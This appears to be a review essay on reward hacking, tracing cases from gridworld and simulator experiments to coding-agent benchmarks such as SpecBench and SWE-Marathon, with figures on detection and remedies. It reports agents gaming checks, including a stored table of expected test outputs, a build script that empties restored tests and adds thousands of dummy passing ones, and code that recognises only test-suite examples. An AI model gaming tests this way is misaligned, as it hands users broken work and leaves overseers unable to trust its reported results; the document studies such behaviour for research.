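Leike and colleagues could detect the failure immediately because they had written a second score, hidden from the agent, that measures what they wanted. In the boat race, this score counts progress around the track, so an agent that steps back and forth scores zero. They tested A2C and Rainbow, two learning algorithms that were recent at the time. Both learned to earn the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden scores. These failures wasted only computing time. Leike and colleagues point out that in real applications the second score exists only implicitly, in what the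 designers want.

Even in a tiny environment, a hidden score that correctly measures the intended objective can give the wrong impression of an agent. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions of the gridworlds to language models without telling them the goal. One grid tests whether an agent lets people switch it off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking's hidden score there was 41, about the estimated maximum, so it appeared to be safe. When the researchers read its reasoning, they found that it had mistaken the off-switch square for an item to collect.

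In the boat race, GPT-5-mini fell into the two-square loop and stayed there, although it noted in its written reasoning that it had been going back and forth. Some of the models' failures in this race may come from confusion about an unstated goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still well below the 48 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached without that instruction.

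### Bugs in the simulator

Flaws in the environment can lead to unintended behavior even when the reward is reasonable. Dharna and colleagues describe a hide-and-seek experiment from 2020, in which the proxy rewarded one team of agents for staying hidden and the other for finding them. The researchers wanted inventive strategies like those people might try. At first the play area had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall and kept running away with it indefinitely. The researchers added boundaries and a penalty for leaving. The seekers later learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders learned to force a ramp out of the play area by pushing it into a corner at the right angle.

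The researchers described these tricks after seeing them during play, and had to repair the environment and repeat training because of them. They did not report how long each trick went unnoticed.

In *Specification gaming*, DeepMind's introduction to its catalogue of such cases, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) argue that simulator bugs are relevant to real applications because the underlying problem is a false assumption by the designer. The designer of a system for directing real traffic could likewise wrongly assume that the routing software has no security holes. Krakovna and colleagues expect designers to make more false assumptions as tasks become too complex for anyone to consider every detail.

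The hide-and-seek case fits this expectation, because its bugs arose from interactions between agents, boxes, ramps and walls. But the agents also became more skilled as training went on, so the effect of the number of parts can't be separated from the effect of optimisation pressure in this case.

Longer tasks can also make a hack less rewarding. Dharna and colleagues describe a Minecraft agent that earned rewards for obtaining items. By clicking on a recipe and closing the inventory at the right moment, it made a crafting table appear without building one. The agent was rewarded for the table but couldn't use it to make a pickaxe, which it needed to reach larger rewards later. The researchers did not see this trick in a version first trained on the opening minutes of human games, and they suspected that this version could already craft items properly. When later rewards depend on actually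 completing earlier steps, faking a step can lower the total score, provided the agent is skilled enough to reach those later rewards.

### The hand that only seemed to grasp

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) replaced the written scoring rule with human judgement in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. An evaluator watched two clips of one to two seconds each and chose the better one, usually within three to five seconds. A program learned to predict these choices, and the agent learned to raise the predicted approval. The method suits tasks that people can recognise but not easily define, such as a backflip.

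OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the human evaluators judge depth. They did not report how they discovered the problem or how many false grasps the evaluators had approved.

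The grasping task probably cost little, as it is unlikely to have been vastly more expensive than the Atari experiments. For those, Christiano and colleagues estimated about $25 for computing and about $36 for five hours of evaluators' time.

The grasping task shows that failures can be hard to see even in simple tasks. It involved one hand, one object and a closed simulator, and success or failure was a physical fact, but the evaluators had a single camera angle that didn't show depth. A person watching the CoastRunners agent would have caught its failure, whereas in the grasping task the viewer's judgement was itself the proxy, so showing the same clips to more people might not have helped. People can also misjudge long texts and programs, but here they misjudged one or two seconds of video.

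Christiano and colleagues also found that the timing of feedback matters. When they collected all of it at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns. This agrees with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument for updating a proxy as the system changes the world, although early feedback on Pong is also limited because it covers only what an untrained agent does.

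### Why these failures were cheap

The experimenters could watch whole runs, see whether the agent had done what they wanted, and reset the environment. Nobody outside the laboratory was affected. Only some of these advantages come from the tasks being simple.

Short runs are easier to watch, and a gridworld run takes at most 100 steps. But length matters less when a failure repeats. The CoastRunners agent kept circling, so any ten seconds of the recording would have revealed the failure, however long the run. A long run is harder to check when the agent does something wrong once partway through and then carries on normally.

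Whether an evaluator can tell if a robot achieved the intended result depends on the task and on what the evaluator can see. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the robot flipped the block over. Anyone who looks at the table can see that the blocks aren't stacked. The grasping task was about as simple, but its evaluators couldn't see the result clearly.

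Simulated environments can be reset and affect no outsiders because they are tests, whatever their complexity. StarCraft and Minecraft are far more complex than a five-by-five grid, yet hacks in those games also waste little more than computing time and repair work. A simple program that sends payments cannot be reset, and its mistakes affect other people immediately.

An experiment on a real fusion reactor had only some of these protections. Dharna and colleagues report that a controller trained by reinforcement learning kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which physicists had thought impossible. It did so partly by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists feared the strategy would eventually break something and asked the team not to use it again, and the team retrained the controller without those coils. The task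 was very complex, but experts who knew the machine were closely examining a two-second run, so they recognised the problem before it caused any reported damage. Products in everyday use rarely get that much attention.

### What the catalogues leave out

Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples by April 2020, from existing lists and from other researchers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), an earlier collection about evolutionary algorithms, says such collections are needed because the stories rarely fit the standard scientific narrative and so tended to circulate only among practitioners. For their 2026 collection, Dharna and colleagues published a call for stories in which AI had surprised its creators. They also approached researchers who might have one, including some who had already told them a story informally.

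A catalogue that omits the hacks nobody noticed can make detection look more reliable than it is. Suppose 100 agents hack simple tasks. If researchers catch 95 of them within a day and never notice the other five, a catalogue could list 95 cases, all caught quickly. If researchers catch only 40 and miss 60, it could list 40 cases, also all caught quickly. Both catalogues would suggest that failures in simple tasks are always found.

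The catalogues rarely record detection delay, even for the failures they include. The 2026 call covered surprising behaviour, but not when it began or when anyone recognised it. Details also change in retelling. Krakovna and colleagues describe the CoastRunners points as a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps towards a goal, but OpenAI described them as the game's own score. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game, although OpenAI trained on it through Universe, its own platform for AI agents. These differences do not change the central story, but a date or a number of hours could easily get lost.

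The collection by Dharna and colleagues is more useful for learning how researchers found the failures, because many of those researchers describe it first-hand. In the following cases, the score indicated success or progress, and someone had to check more than the score to find the failure.

| Task | What the researchers saw first | What the system was doing | How they found out |
|---|---|---|---|
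| Win small battles in StarCraft II | Rising reward | Leaving the area where it had control, so that the game's built-in AI took over the fighting | They looked at the behaviour |
| Reach a character called the Oracle in the dungeon game NetHack | An unprecedented 40% success rate | Eating a mould that causes hallucinations, until another monster looked like the Oracle | They analysed the runs |
| Evolve a circuit that produces a steady 25 kHz signal | A near-perfect score | Picking up radio waves from nearby computers | They examined the output with an oscilloscope |

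The circuit had by far the simplest task of the three, but its score was just as misleading. It was a physical device in a laboratory, so its environment included radio waves that the researchers had not considered. The scoring program also sampled the signal for only two milliseconds, too short to reveal that the frequency fluctuated.

The NetHack case also offers some evidence about how an agent's capability matters. Earlier algorithms had not found the hallucination trick in the same environment. The researchers speculated that their agent explored more deeply because its rewards came partly from a language model's judgement of what progress looks like. If they are right, a stronger search exposed a flaw that was already in the task.

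Dharna and colleagues expect misaligned behaviour to be harder to detect and substantially more harmful in real-world deployment than in controlled evaluations. This is plausible, since a deployed system can't simply be reset after a failure and can affect people outside the experiment. But they support the claim with hypothetical cases, such as the boat-racing agent driving a real car. Their collection contains no matched pair of failures, one in a test and one in deployment, that would show how much longer the deployment failure took to find.

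## Experiments in traffic, epidemic and medical simulators

In 2022, Pan and colleagues presented some of the first systematic experiments on what makes reward hacking worse. Individual cases cannot show this because each involves a different agent, task and score, so the researchers kept each task and its faulty reward the same and varied the agent. Stronger agents often scored higher on the proxy objective and lower on the intended one, and the intended score sometimes fell suddenly.

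These experiments are dated, since their agents were small neural networks trained from scratch on a single simulator, unlike current language models. But researchers were still using the same simulators in 2026, and the experiments' method of separating the agent from the task remains useful.

### Four simulators and nine faulty rewards

In the traffic simulator, the agent sets the acceleration of a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers. In the COVID simulator, whose population resembles that of Austin, Texas, it receives test results every day and then raises, lowers or keeps the level of restrictions. In the insulin simulator, it chooses a dose every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth environment is River Raid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane along a river and shoots at enemies.

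Pan and colleagues wrote an intended objective for each simulator and nine deliberately faulty proxies. For each proxy, they trained networks of many sizes. The largest network had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulator.

| Simulator | Intended objective | Fault in the proxy | Did the intended objective fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
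| Traffic | Short commutes and smooth driving | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Same | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Same | Mean speed in place of commute time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Same | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID | Low health, economic and political costs | Too little weight on health | No |
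| COVID | Same | No political cost | Yes, suddenly |
| Insulin | Low expected cost of treatment | Health risk in place of cost | Yes, gradually |
| River Raid | Points and smooth movement | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| River Raid | Points | A penalty for shooting | No |

Performance on the intended objective fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, the drop occurred through what Pan and colleagues call a phase transition, where the agent's behaviour changes qualitatively once the network passes a certain size.

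### Why stopping a car raises the mean speed

The clearest phase transition occurred in a simulation of a highway where cars join from an on-ramp. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded the mean speed of all the cars. Smaller neural networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the cars on the highway. Larger ones kept the autonomous car stopped on the ramp.

In an invented example, 20 cars are on a four-kilometre route, 18 on the highway and two on the ramp, with the autonomous car at the front of the ramp. If it merges, all the cars average 80 km/h and finish in three minutes. If it stops, the highway cars can drive at 100 km/h while the two on the ramp stay at zero. The mean speed, which is the proxy score, then rises to (18 × 100 + 2 × 0) / 20 = 90 km/h. It stays high because other cars replace those that leave the highway.

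The 18 highway cars now finish in 2.4 minutes instead of three. After an hour, though, the two cars on the ramp have been stuck for 60 minutes, and the mean commute for the original 20 cars is 8.2 minutes. Each further hour adds six minutes. Mean speed and mean commute diverge because a stopped car's speed can't fall below zero, which limits how much it lowers the mean speed, while its commute can grow without limit. This is close to the condition in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, where the worst losses come from something outside the proxy that can get worse without limit.

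Pan and colleagues attribute the difference between small and large networks to optimisation power, but they didn't isolate the effect of the extra parameters. One plausible explanation is that stopping a car cuts its speed to zero immediately but speeds up the highway only later, so the agent has to learn that the later gain outweighs the early loss.

### Early lockdowns and expensive insulin

When the COVID proxy left out political cost, larger networks imposed restrictions much sooner than smaller ones. This controlled the epidemic well, keeping intensive-care use low without the restrictions ever having to become as strict. But the larger networks did worse on the intended objective because it includes a political cost for restricting people while few are visibly ill.

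In the insulin case, the proxy was a medical measure of the patient's glucose risk, and the intended objective was the expected cost of treatment, including hospital visits. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced a unit of insulin at $0.32 and an emergency visit for low blood sugar at $1,350, and found that treatment by the larger networks cost more overall. At those prices, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, so a hypothetical treatment plan that uses ten extra units a day would have to prevent almost one visit a year to pay for itself.

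Many people would prefer the larger networks' policies in the medical and epidemic simulators. A patient with good insurance would probably choose the safer treatment, and some voters would choose the early lockdown. The experiments show that scores on a proxy and on the intended objective can diverge as networks grow. They are weaker evidence of harm, because two of the five falls in the intended objective's score are losses only to someone who shares the particular values that the researchers specified.

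### Other ways to strengthen an agent

A larger network isn't always a more capable agent, so Pan and colleagues also varied three other things.

- Training time, in River Raid. With too little weight on smooth movement, the proxy and the intended objective rose together at first. With more training, the intended objective fell.
- Fineness of action, in traffic. The researchers rounded the agent's accelerations to coarser or finer steps. Finer control left the proxy score about the same and lowered the intended objective.
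- Quality of observation, in COVID. More random testing gave the agent a better picture of the epidemic. The proxy score again changed little, and the intended objective fell slightly.

In the traffic and COVID experiments, the score barely changed while the real outcome got worse, so the problem would be hard to detect from the score. A suspiciously high score may at least prompt someone to investigate, as it might have in CoastRunners.

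Phase transitions also make it hard to extrapolate from small models, which developers often test first because they are cheaper. If performance on the intended objective holds steady across all the small models and then collapses at the next size up, developers could not predict the collapse from the earlier trend. They would have to measure performance on the intended objective again at the new size, and outside a simulator they may not be able to.

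### Why an early correlation did not protect

Pan and colleagues found that an agent could go on to hack a proxy even when the proxy had correlated highly with the intended objective early in training. An early check of this correlation can therefore miss later hacking.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) turned this explanation into a definition of reward hacking. Designers usually choose a proxy with ordinary behaviour in mind. Among human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, since drivers rarely stop on an on-ramp indefinitely. A correlation measured on ordinary driving therefore provides almost no information about the effect of stopping there. Training then moves the agent towards whatever scores well, including situations too rare to have affected the correlation.

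The paper calls the ordinary behaviour the base or reference policy. Under its definition, reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on a correlated proxy does worse on the intended objective than the reference policy. This test is stricter than asking whether the agent fell short of the best possible result, and it gives designers a natural fallback, which is to keep the reference policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues also proved how much improvement a correlation can guarantee:

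gain in intended objective ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations. The correlation is r. χ² measures how far the situations and actions produced by the new policy differ from those produced by the reference policy. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows quickly if the new policy often produces situations and actions that are rare under the reference policy.

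For a proxy gain of one standard deviation and a correlation of 0.9, the formula guarantees some real improvement only while χ² is below about 5. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about 50. A better proxy lets the agent move further from ordinary behaviour before the guarantee fails, but there is still a limit unless the correlation is 1. There is no guarantee if the agent enters a situation that the reference policy never reaches.

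### Comparing an unknown policy with a trusted one

Since the score can mislead, Pan and colleagues proposed detecting bad policies by their behaviour. They built a benchmark from the traffic and COVID agents. One of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable or problematic according to the intended objective and dropped the unclear cases. A detector is given a trusted policy, a small or medium-sized network that does not hack its reward, and must classify an unknown policy without access to the intended objective.

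The researchers tested detectors that ran the policies, compared the probabilities each policy gave to the available actions, and combined the differences over all the steps into a single number. The larger the number, the more suspicious the policy. They scored the detectors by AUROC, which is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 45% to 89%, depending on the detector and the task, and different detectors did best on different tasks.

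A score of 89% would be useful in practice, but a developer facing a new kind of hack would not know in advance which detector to trust. One problem is that a policy can differ from the trusted one because it is better. Another is that small differences in actions can add up to large consequences, as Laidlaw and colleagues showed in the insulin simulator. Their hacking policy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each decision, so the two would have looked very similar in a comparison of actions, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

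In a long task, a small difference between two policies' actions can lead to a large difference in outcomes. Suppose that at every step a trusted policy has a 0.1% chance of entering a harmful state that it can't leave, and an unknown policy has a 1% chance. The difference in actions is less than one percentage point however long the task is. After one step, both policies have almost certainly avoided the harmful state. After 288 steps, which is one day of five-minute decisions, the trusted policy has a 25% chance of being in that state and the unknown policy has a 94% chance. Laidlaw and colleagues proved more generally that almost no penalty based on differences in actions can guarantee that an agent does at least as well as the trusted policy. The problem disappears in a one-step task, where comparing actions amounts to comparing the situations they lead to.

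Of the findings from these simulators, this one bears most directly on complexity and detection. It shows that one easy method of checking, which is sound for a single decision, can fail when decisions build on each other, but it doesn't show that longer tasks produce more hacks. Laidlaw and colleagues noted that chatbot training at the time treated each answer as a single decision. They expected the difference to start mattering once developers trained language models over many turns or with tools, both of which developers now do.

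### Later attempts to prevent the hacks

Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents on the traffic, COVID and insulin simulators and on a small gridworld, where a robot is supposed to water tomatoes but can instead stand where every tomato looks watered. They compared two ways of keeping an agent close to the reference policy: penalising differences in its actions, as developers commonly do with chatbots, and penalising differences in the situations it reaches, which a second network has to estimate. The table gives scores on the intended objective, where higher is better, as the median of five runs with the best setting for each method.

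| | Traffic (thousands) | COVID | Insulin (thousands) | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Penalty on situations | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the intended objective | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone did much worse than the reference policy in all four simulators. The penalty on actions prevented this collapse, but in the COVID and insulin simulators the agent did no better than the reference policy. The penalty on situations did better in all four. In traffic and insulin, it recovered about 85% of the improvement from training directly on the intended objective. In COVID it recovered only about 21%, perhaps because that proxy omits political cost and staying close to ordinary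 behaviour gives the agent no information about what is missing.

For the "insulin" column, Laidlaw and colleagues swapped the two objectives of the 2022 experiment, so the column doesn't repeat that experiment. Their proxy rewards low cost, and their intended objective is the patient's health. They also tuned the training so that agents would hack the proxy when no remedy was applied. The table is therefore good evidence about the remedies, but it can't show how often hacking would occur without that tuning.

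The detailed results weakly suggest that sudden changes are a property of the task. In the traffic simulator, doubling the penalty on situations changed the typical result from −54,350 to −1,350. The five runs at the higher penalty differed enormously, so some of them were probably still hacking. In the insulin simulator, the result improved step by step as the penalty grew. This matches what Pan and colleagues saw when they varied network size, where results fell suddenly in the traffic simulator and gradually in the insulin one, although a weaker penalty is not the same as a larger network and the insulin objectives were different.

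Designers also have to choose the strength of the penalty carefully, and the best settings in the table were chosen by their results on the intended objective. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that nobody could do this in practice, because designers cannot measure the intended objective. They also found that agents trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method still reached some situations that the reference policy never covers, where the guarantee does not apply. The network meant to detect these situations had received too little training, and training it more thoroughly reduced the problem considerably.

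Liu and colleagues proposed training the agent against the least favourable intended objective that still has an assumed correlation with the proxy. On average, their agent did better than the earlier method under such worst-case objectives and remained competitive on the actual one. The first result is unsurprising, since the method optimises for the worst case. Designers still have to guess the correlation, and the values the method selected ranged from 0.3 for the traffic simulator to 0.9 for the insulin simulator.

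Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tried to correct the proxy reward itself. An evaluator compares pairs of complete runs, one from the agent and one from a reference policy, and chooses the better run. When the choice contradicts the proxy, the method learns a correction, mostly by lowering the reward for the rejected run. A few corrections may be enough, since a proxy can reward nearly all behavior correctly and still be wrong about one case, such as parking on the ramp. On the simulators from 2022, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

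In these experiments, however, the evaluator was a program that computed its preferences from the intended objective, with some random error. The results show that a few dependable judgements can repair a faulty reward. They do not show whether a person watching a long run would notice what is wrong with it, and a person who watched only the highway would probably prefer the wrong run.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) used the traffic, COVID and insulin simulators to study how to write reward functions from natural-language descriptions. It sets two intended objectives for each simulator and describes each objective in two ways, one that a person in charge could realistically give and one that is probably more specific than such a person could manage. Using two objectives is a sensible change, because much of the difficulty in the insulin example is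 deciding which objective the designers ought to have.

### Capability is not complexity

In their 2022 experiments, Pan and colleagues varied the power of the agent within each environment, but never made an environment more complex while keeping the agent the same. The experiments therefore don't directly test whether complexity makes misspecification worse, though the results are consistent with it. As networks grew, the intended objective fell under five of the seven faulty rewards in the realistic simulators and under neither of the two in the Atari game.

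The contrast with Atari is only suggestive. If the five falls had been distributed at random among the nine cases, neither Atari case would have had one about one time in six. The faults in the objectives also differed. The penalty for shooting in River Raid was nearly harmless because better pilots survived longer and collected points for getting further along the river, a reason unrelated to the game's simplicity. The intended objective did fall in River Raid when the researchers increased training time instead of network size.

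River Raid may not be the simplest of the four environments, since its agent works from raw images and has 18 possible actions. The COVID simulator, whose agent has only three, is the simplest in the study by number of actions, and it produced a phase transition.

The gridworld results in Laidlaw and colleagues' table also don't establish whether complexity makes a misspecified objective more harmful. Training on the proxy made the result 25 times worse than the reference policy in traffic and 60% worse in the gridworld, but each environment has its own units and proxy. Scoring commutes differently would change the traffic figure even if the traffic stayed the same.

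The confusion matters outside simulators because people tend to give complex tasks to capable systems. In this invented example, the figures are exploit rates:

| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Simple environment | 5% | 20% |
| Complex environment | 5% | 20% |

Complexity has no effect here. But if companies use the weaker agent for simple work and the stronger one for complex work, an observer will see a rate of 5% for simple work and 20% for complex work, and may conclude that complexity quadrupled the rate. To avoid this mistake, researchers have to run the same agent in both environments.

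Even that comparison can be hard to interpret, because a more complex environment may contain more hacks but also make each one harder to find. A weak agent might hack less there than in a simpler environment because it never discovers how, while a stronger agent might hack more. The effect of complexity would then depend on the agent and could not be summarized in a single number.

Capability and complexity can also overlap, since more COVID testing gives the agent better information but also changes its environment. The cleanest experiments keep the model, its tools and its information fixed and increase only the size of the task. They also have to measure capability instead of assuming its effect, since stronger agents do not always behave worse. In later experiments with programming tasks, weaker models show a larger gap between visible and real success.

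## Experiments in which the software task grows

Programming is a good way to test the effect of task size because researchers can ask the same agent for a small program and a large one and check both automatically. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) sets 30 programming tasks, though its full list contains 31, for coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands. The smallest task is a parser for the JSON data format, about 1,500 lines long in the reference version supplied with the task. The largest is an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

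### Visible and held-out tests

For each task, the agent gets a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests, and it can revise its program and rerun the tests over many steps. The visible tests mostly check one feature at a time. Afterwards, the researchers run held-out tests, which check whether the same features work together. The specification warns that people will use the program in this way, so a program that follows it should pass both sets. The measure of reward hacking is the difference:

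gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Suppose the task is a small database with one table of employees and one of departments. Four visible tests check whether the program can list rows, join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. An agent writes separate code for each operation and passes all four tests. A held-out test then requires a list of the departments with more than ten employees. The program has to join the tables, group the result by department name and keep the large groups. It fails because the grouping code looks for the department name only in the employee table's own columns, not in the columns added by the join. If the program passes two of five such held-out tests, the gap between its visible and held-out pass rates is 100% − 40%, or 60 points.

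The numbers above are invented, but this failure occurred in one run on the benchmark's database task. A program that treated each operation separately passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones.

### Larger programs, larger gaps

Zhao and colleagues carried out about 2,000 runs using Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, so the visible score hardly distinguished good programs from bad ones, but held-out scores varied widely. The largest gap between visible and held-out scores was 21 points on tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one.

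The paper also fits a trend to the 90th percentile of the gap, which only one run in ten exceeds. On that trend, the gap rises by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code length (28 in the paper's abstract). The kernel is about 73 times as long as the JSON parser, so the trend line rises by about 50 points between them. Each agent attempted both small and large tasks, so the trend can't simply reflect people giving larger tasks to different models.

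Code length explains only about a fifth of the variation between runs, though (R² = 0.21). Zhao and colleagues point out that some small programs have features that interact in difficult ways, while some large ones divide into independent modules. They think the gap grows because the connections inside a program grow in number faster than the tests do.

In their benchmark, the number of visible tests barely changed with program size. Tasks below 10,000 lines average 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, or one test for every 96 lines. Tasks above 25,000 lines average 45,600 lines and 54 tests, or one for every 840. Coverage therefore probably fell as the programs grew, much as Wang and Huang's model assumes. Because the trend combines the effects of larger programs and thinner testing, we can't tell from it whether the gap would have grown if the number of tests had increased in proportion to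 program size.

In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers added visible tests that combine several features and left the held-out tests unchanged. The gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler task rose by 25 points, and on several others it barely moved. The database task has only 11 held-out tests, so its improvement amounts to about three tests. Better coverage seems to help by giving an agent a reason to combine the features, so it doesn't help when the agent is unable to combine them.

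### More search and stronger models

An outer search program controlled each agent, prompting it for new versions and selecting which to develop further. Zhao and colleagues compared three such programs. AIDE explores several branches, Linear keeps revising the latest version, and Autoresearch revises along a single line but keeps a copy of the best version so far. AIDE and Autoresearch choose between versions by their scores on the visible tests, while Linear returns its last version whatever its score. With all three, the typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and the largest gaps often grew.

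On the C compiler task, Codex saved the expected output for each visible test program in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, it had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

Zhao and colleagues work at Weco AI, which, according to the project page for its *AIDE ML*, develops AIDE and sells a product that extends it. The company therefore has an interest in these comparisons, though the results don't particularly favour AIDE. It gave the best held-out scores with Codex but the largest gap with OpenCode.

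An earlier study by the same team, included in the paper's appendix, varied the amount of search while keeping the tasks the same. Agents tried to speed up 43 small programs for graphics chips. They could see how fast each program ran alone, but not whether it made the training of a whole model faster. The share of tasks with a visible gain but no real one rose from 26% after ten steps to 58% after a hundred. Because the tasks did not change, the increase came from optimisation pressure. The study probably counts some legitimate improvements as hacking, because doubling the speed of a program that accounts for 1% of training time speeds up training by only about half a percent, which measurement noise can easily hide.

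In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps, if MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, is a fair measure of strength. Weak and strong models had similar visible scores, but the weak ones did much worse on the held-out tests. Strength did not guarantee a small gap, however. Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points with all three search programs.

By contrast, Pan and colleagues' larger networks often did worse on the intended objective, probably because the proxies differ. In the traffic simulator, parking a car on the ramp scored better than merging, so an agent had to behave badly to get the highest score. In SpecBench, a correct program also passes every visible test, so a strong agent can get the highest score by writing one. A weak agent can patch each visible failure separately but may be unable to build the shared structure that the held-out tests require.

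### How much of the gap is gaming

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking. But when they sorted the programs by type of failure, they found few deliberate exploits. Far more programs had features that worked only in isolation or failed on unusual inputs. They say the database program was not a deliberate hack either. The distinction may not matter to someone who relies on the database, but it affects how to interpret the trend with program size.

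Ordinary bugs can produce the same trend, even if the agent becomes no more inclined to game the tests. Suppose an agent honestly fixes every failure it can see, so that it passes all the visible tests, and each connection between features has a 5% chance of containing a bug. A held-out test that depends on four connections then has an 81% chance of passing, so the expected gap between the visible and held-out pass rates is 19 points. With twenty connections, the chance of passing falls to 36% and the expected gap grows to 64 points.

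A low gap can also be misleading, because a program that doesn't work at all fails both sets of tests and has a gap of zero. On the C compiler task, some of AIDE's runs ended this way, while others had gaps of up to 99 points, with a median of 55. Anyone using the measure therefore has to look at the held-out score as well.

Zhao and colleagues also ran the tests on a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. Nobody had developed it against SpecBench's visible tests, so gaming them can't explain its gap of 14.5 points (97.8% on the visible tests against 83.3% on the held-out tests). Nearly all its failures were on tests that check whether a compiler rejects invalid programs, and its developers had relied on a large public test suite that contains only valid ones. The held-out tests for this task therefore do more than combine features that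 the visible tests cover, and the gap partly measures what the earlier tests left out.

This compiler is longer than any reference program in the benchmark, but its gap is far below the 55-point median for unsupervised agents on the same task. Supervision and a suite of more than 900 test programs may explain the smaller gap. However, the comparison favors the compiler because 150 of the 299 held-out tests come from the suite it was built to pass. If it passed all 150, its gap on the other 149 would be about 31 points.

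Hidden tests can also fail correct programs. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, another programming benchmark, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some hidden tests checked for requirements that the instructions left out, and others accepted only one way of writing the program when several would do. SpecBench is partly protected against this because each task's reference program passes both sets of tests. This shows that the tests can be passed, but the specification may still omit something an agent needs to pass them.

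Reading the code may catch deliberate gaming better than running more tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on, for example by editing the test files. A language model that judged the solutions was highly effective at detecting cheating in clear cases, and held-out tests added very little. These problems need programs of perhaps 10 to 100 lines, so the finding may not hold for a program too long for the judge to examine closely. Any reader would notice the table of stored answers, but the faulty database code looks like normal work.

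### Much longer tasks with much heavier checking

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) used tasks that they estimate would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours. One task is to rewrite Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, in another programming language. They tested 13 combinations of agent and model five times on each of 20 tasks, for a total of 1,300 runs. No combination solved more than 30% of the tasks, although the public leaderboard has since changed, according to the summary of a conference talk, *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, 2026).

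A language model then read the record of each run to look for shortcuts. It found at least an attempt at one in 13.8% of the runs. In 10.2%, or 132 runs, the agent submitted work that contained a deliberate way around the checks. All 132 received a score of zero.

Agents attempted shortcuts on 15 of the 20 tasks. That count depends heavily on the number of runs per task, which was 65, so it can sound more alarming than the rate per run. If each run had an independent 2% chance of containing an attempt, 73% of tasks would have at least one, close to the observed 75%.

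On the same SWE-Marathon tasks, GPT-5.5 submitted a shortcut in 26% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%, so long tasks evidently don't lead every capable model to cheat. The benchmark has no short tasks for comparison, so it can't show whether length raised the rate for any model. Testing that would require an experiment that varies task length while keeping the opportunity to cheat fixed.

Some of the attempts were elaborate. The Kubernetes task required at least 3,000 passing tests. After about 25 steps, an agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro concluded that doing the task honestly was infeasible. It wrote a build script that would wait for the checker to restore the original tests, then empty them and add 3,005 dummy tests that always passed. In another task, an agent did substantial honest work on an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in browsers. Around step 1,500,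 it replaced the part that should recognise invalid programs with code that recognised the invalid examples in the test suite. The researchers caught this because their checker rebuilds those tests from the specification before scoring.

### What the checking costs

Desai and colleagues argue that reviewers can usually remove the obvious shortcuts from short tasks before releasing a benchmark, but that this is much harder for long tasks. An agent that works for hours has time to examine the tests and the infrastructure around them. A large project also needs several kinds of checks, and the agent can try to exploit each kind. Attempted exploits used between 5% and 45% as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as an honest run on the same task. This saving may well grow with the length of the honest solution, though the paper doesn't measure that.

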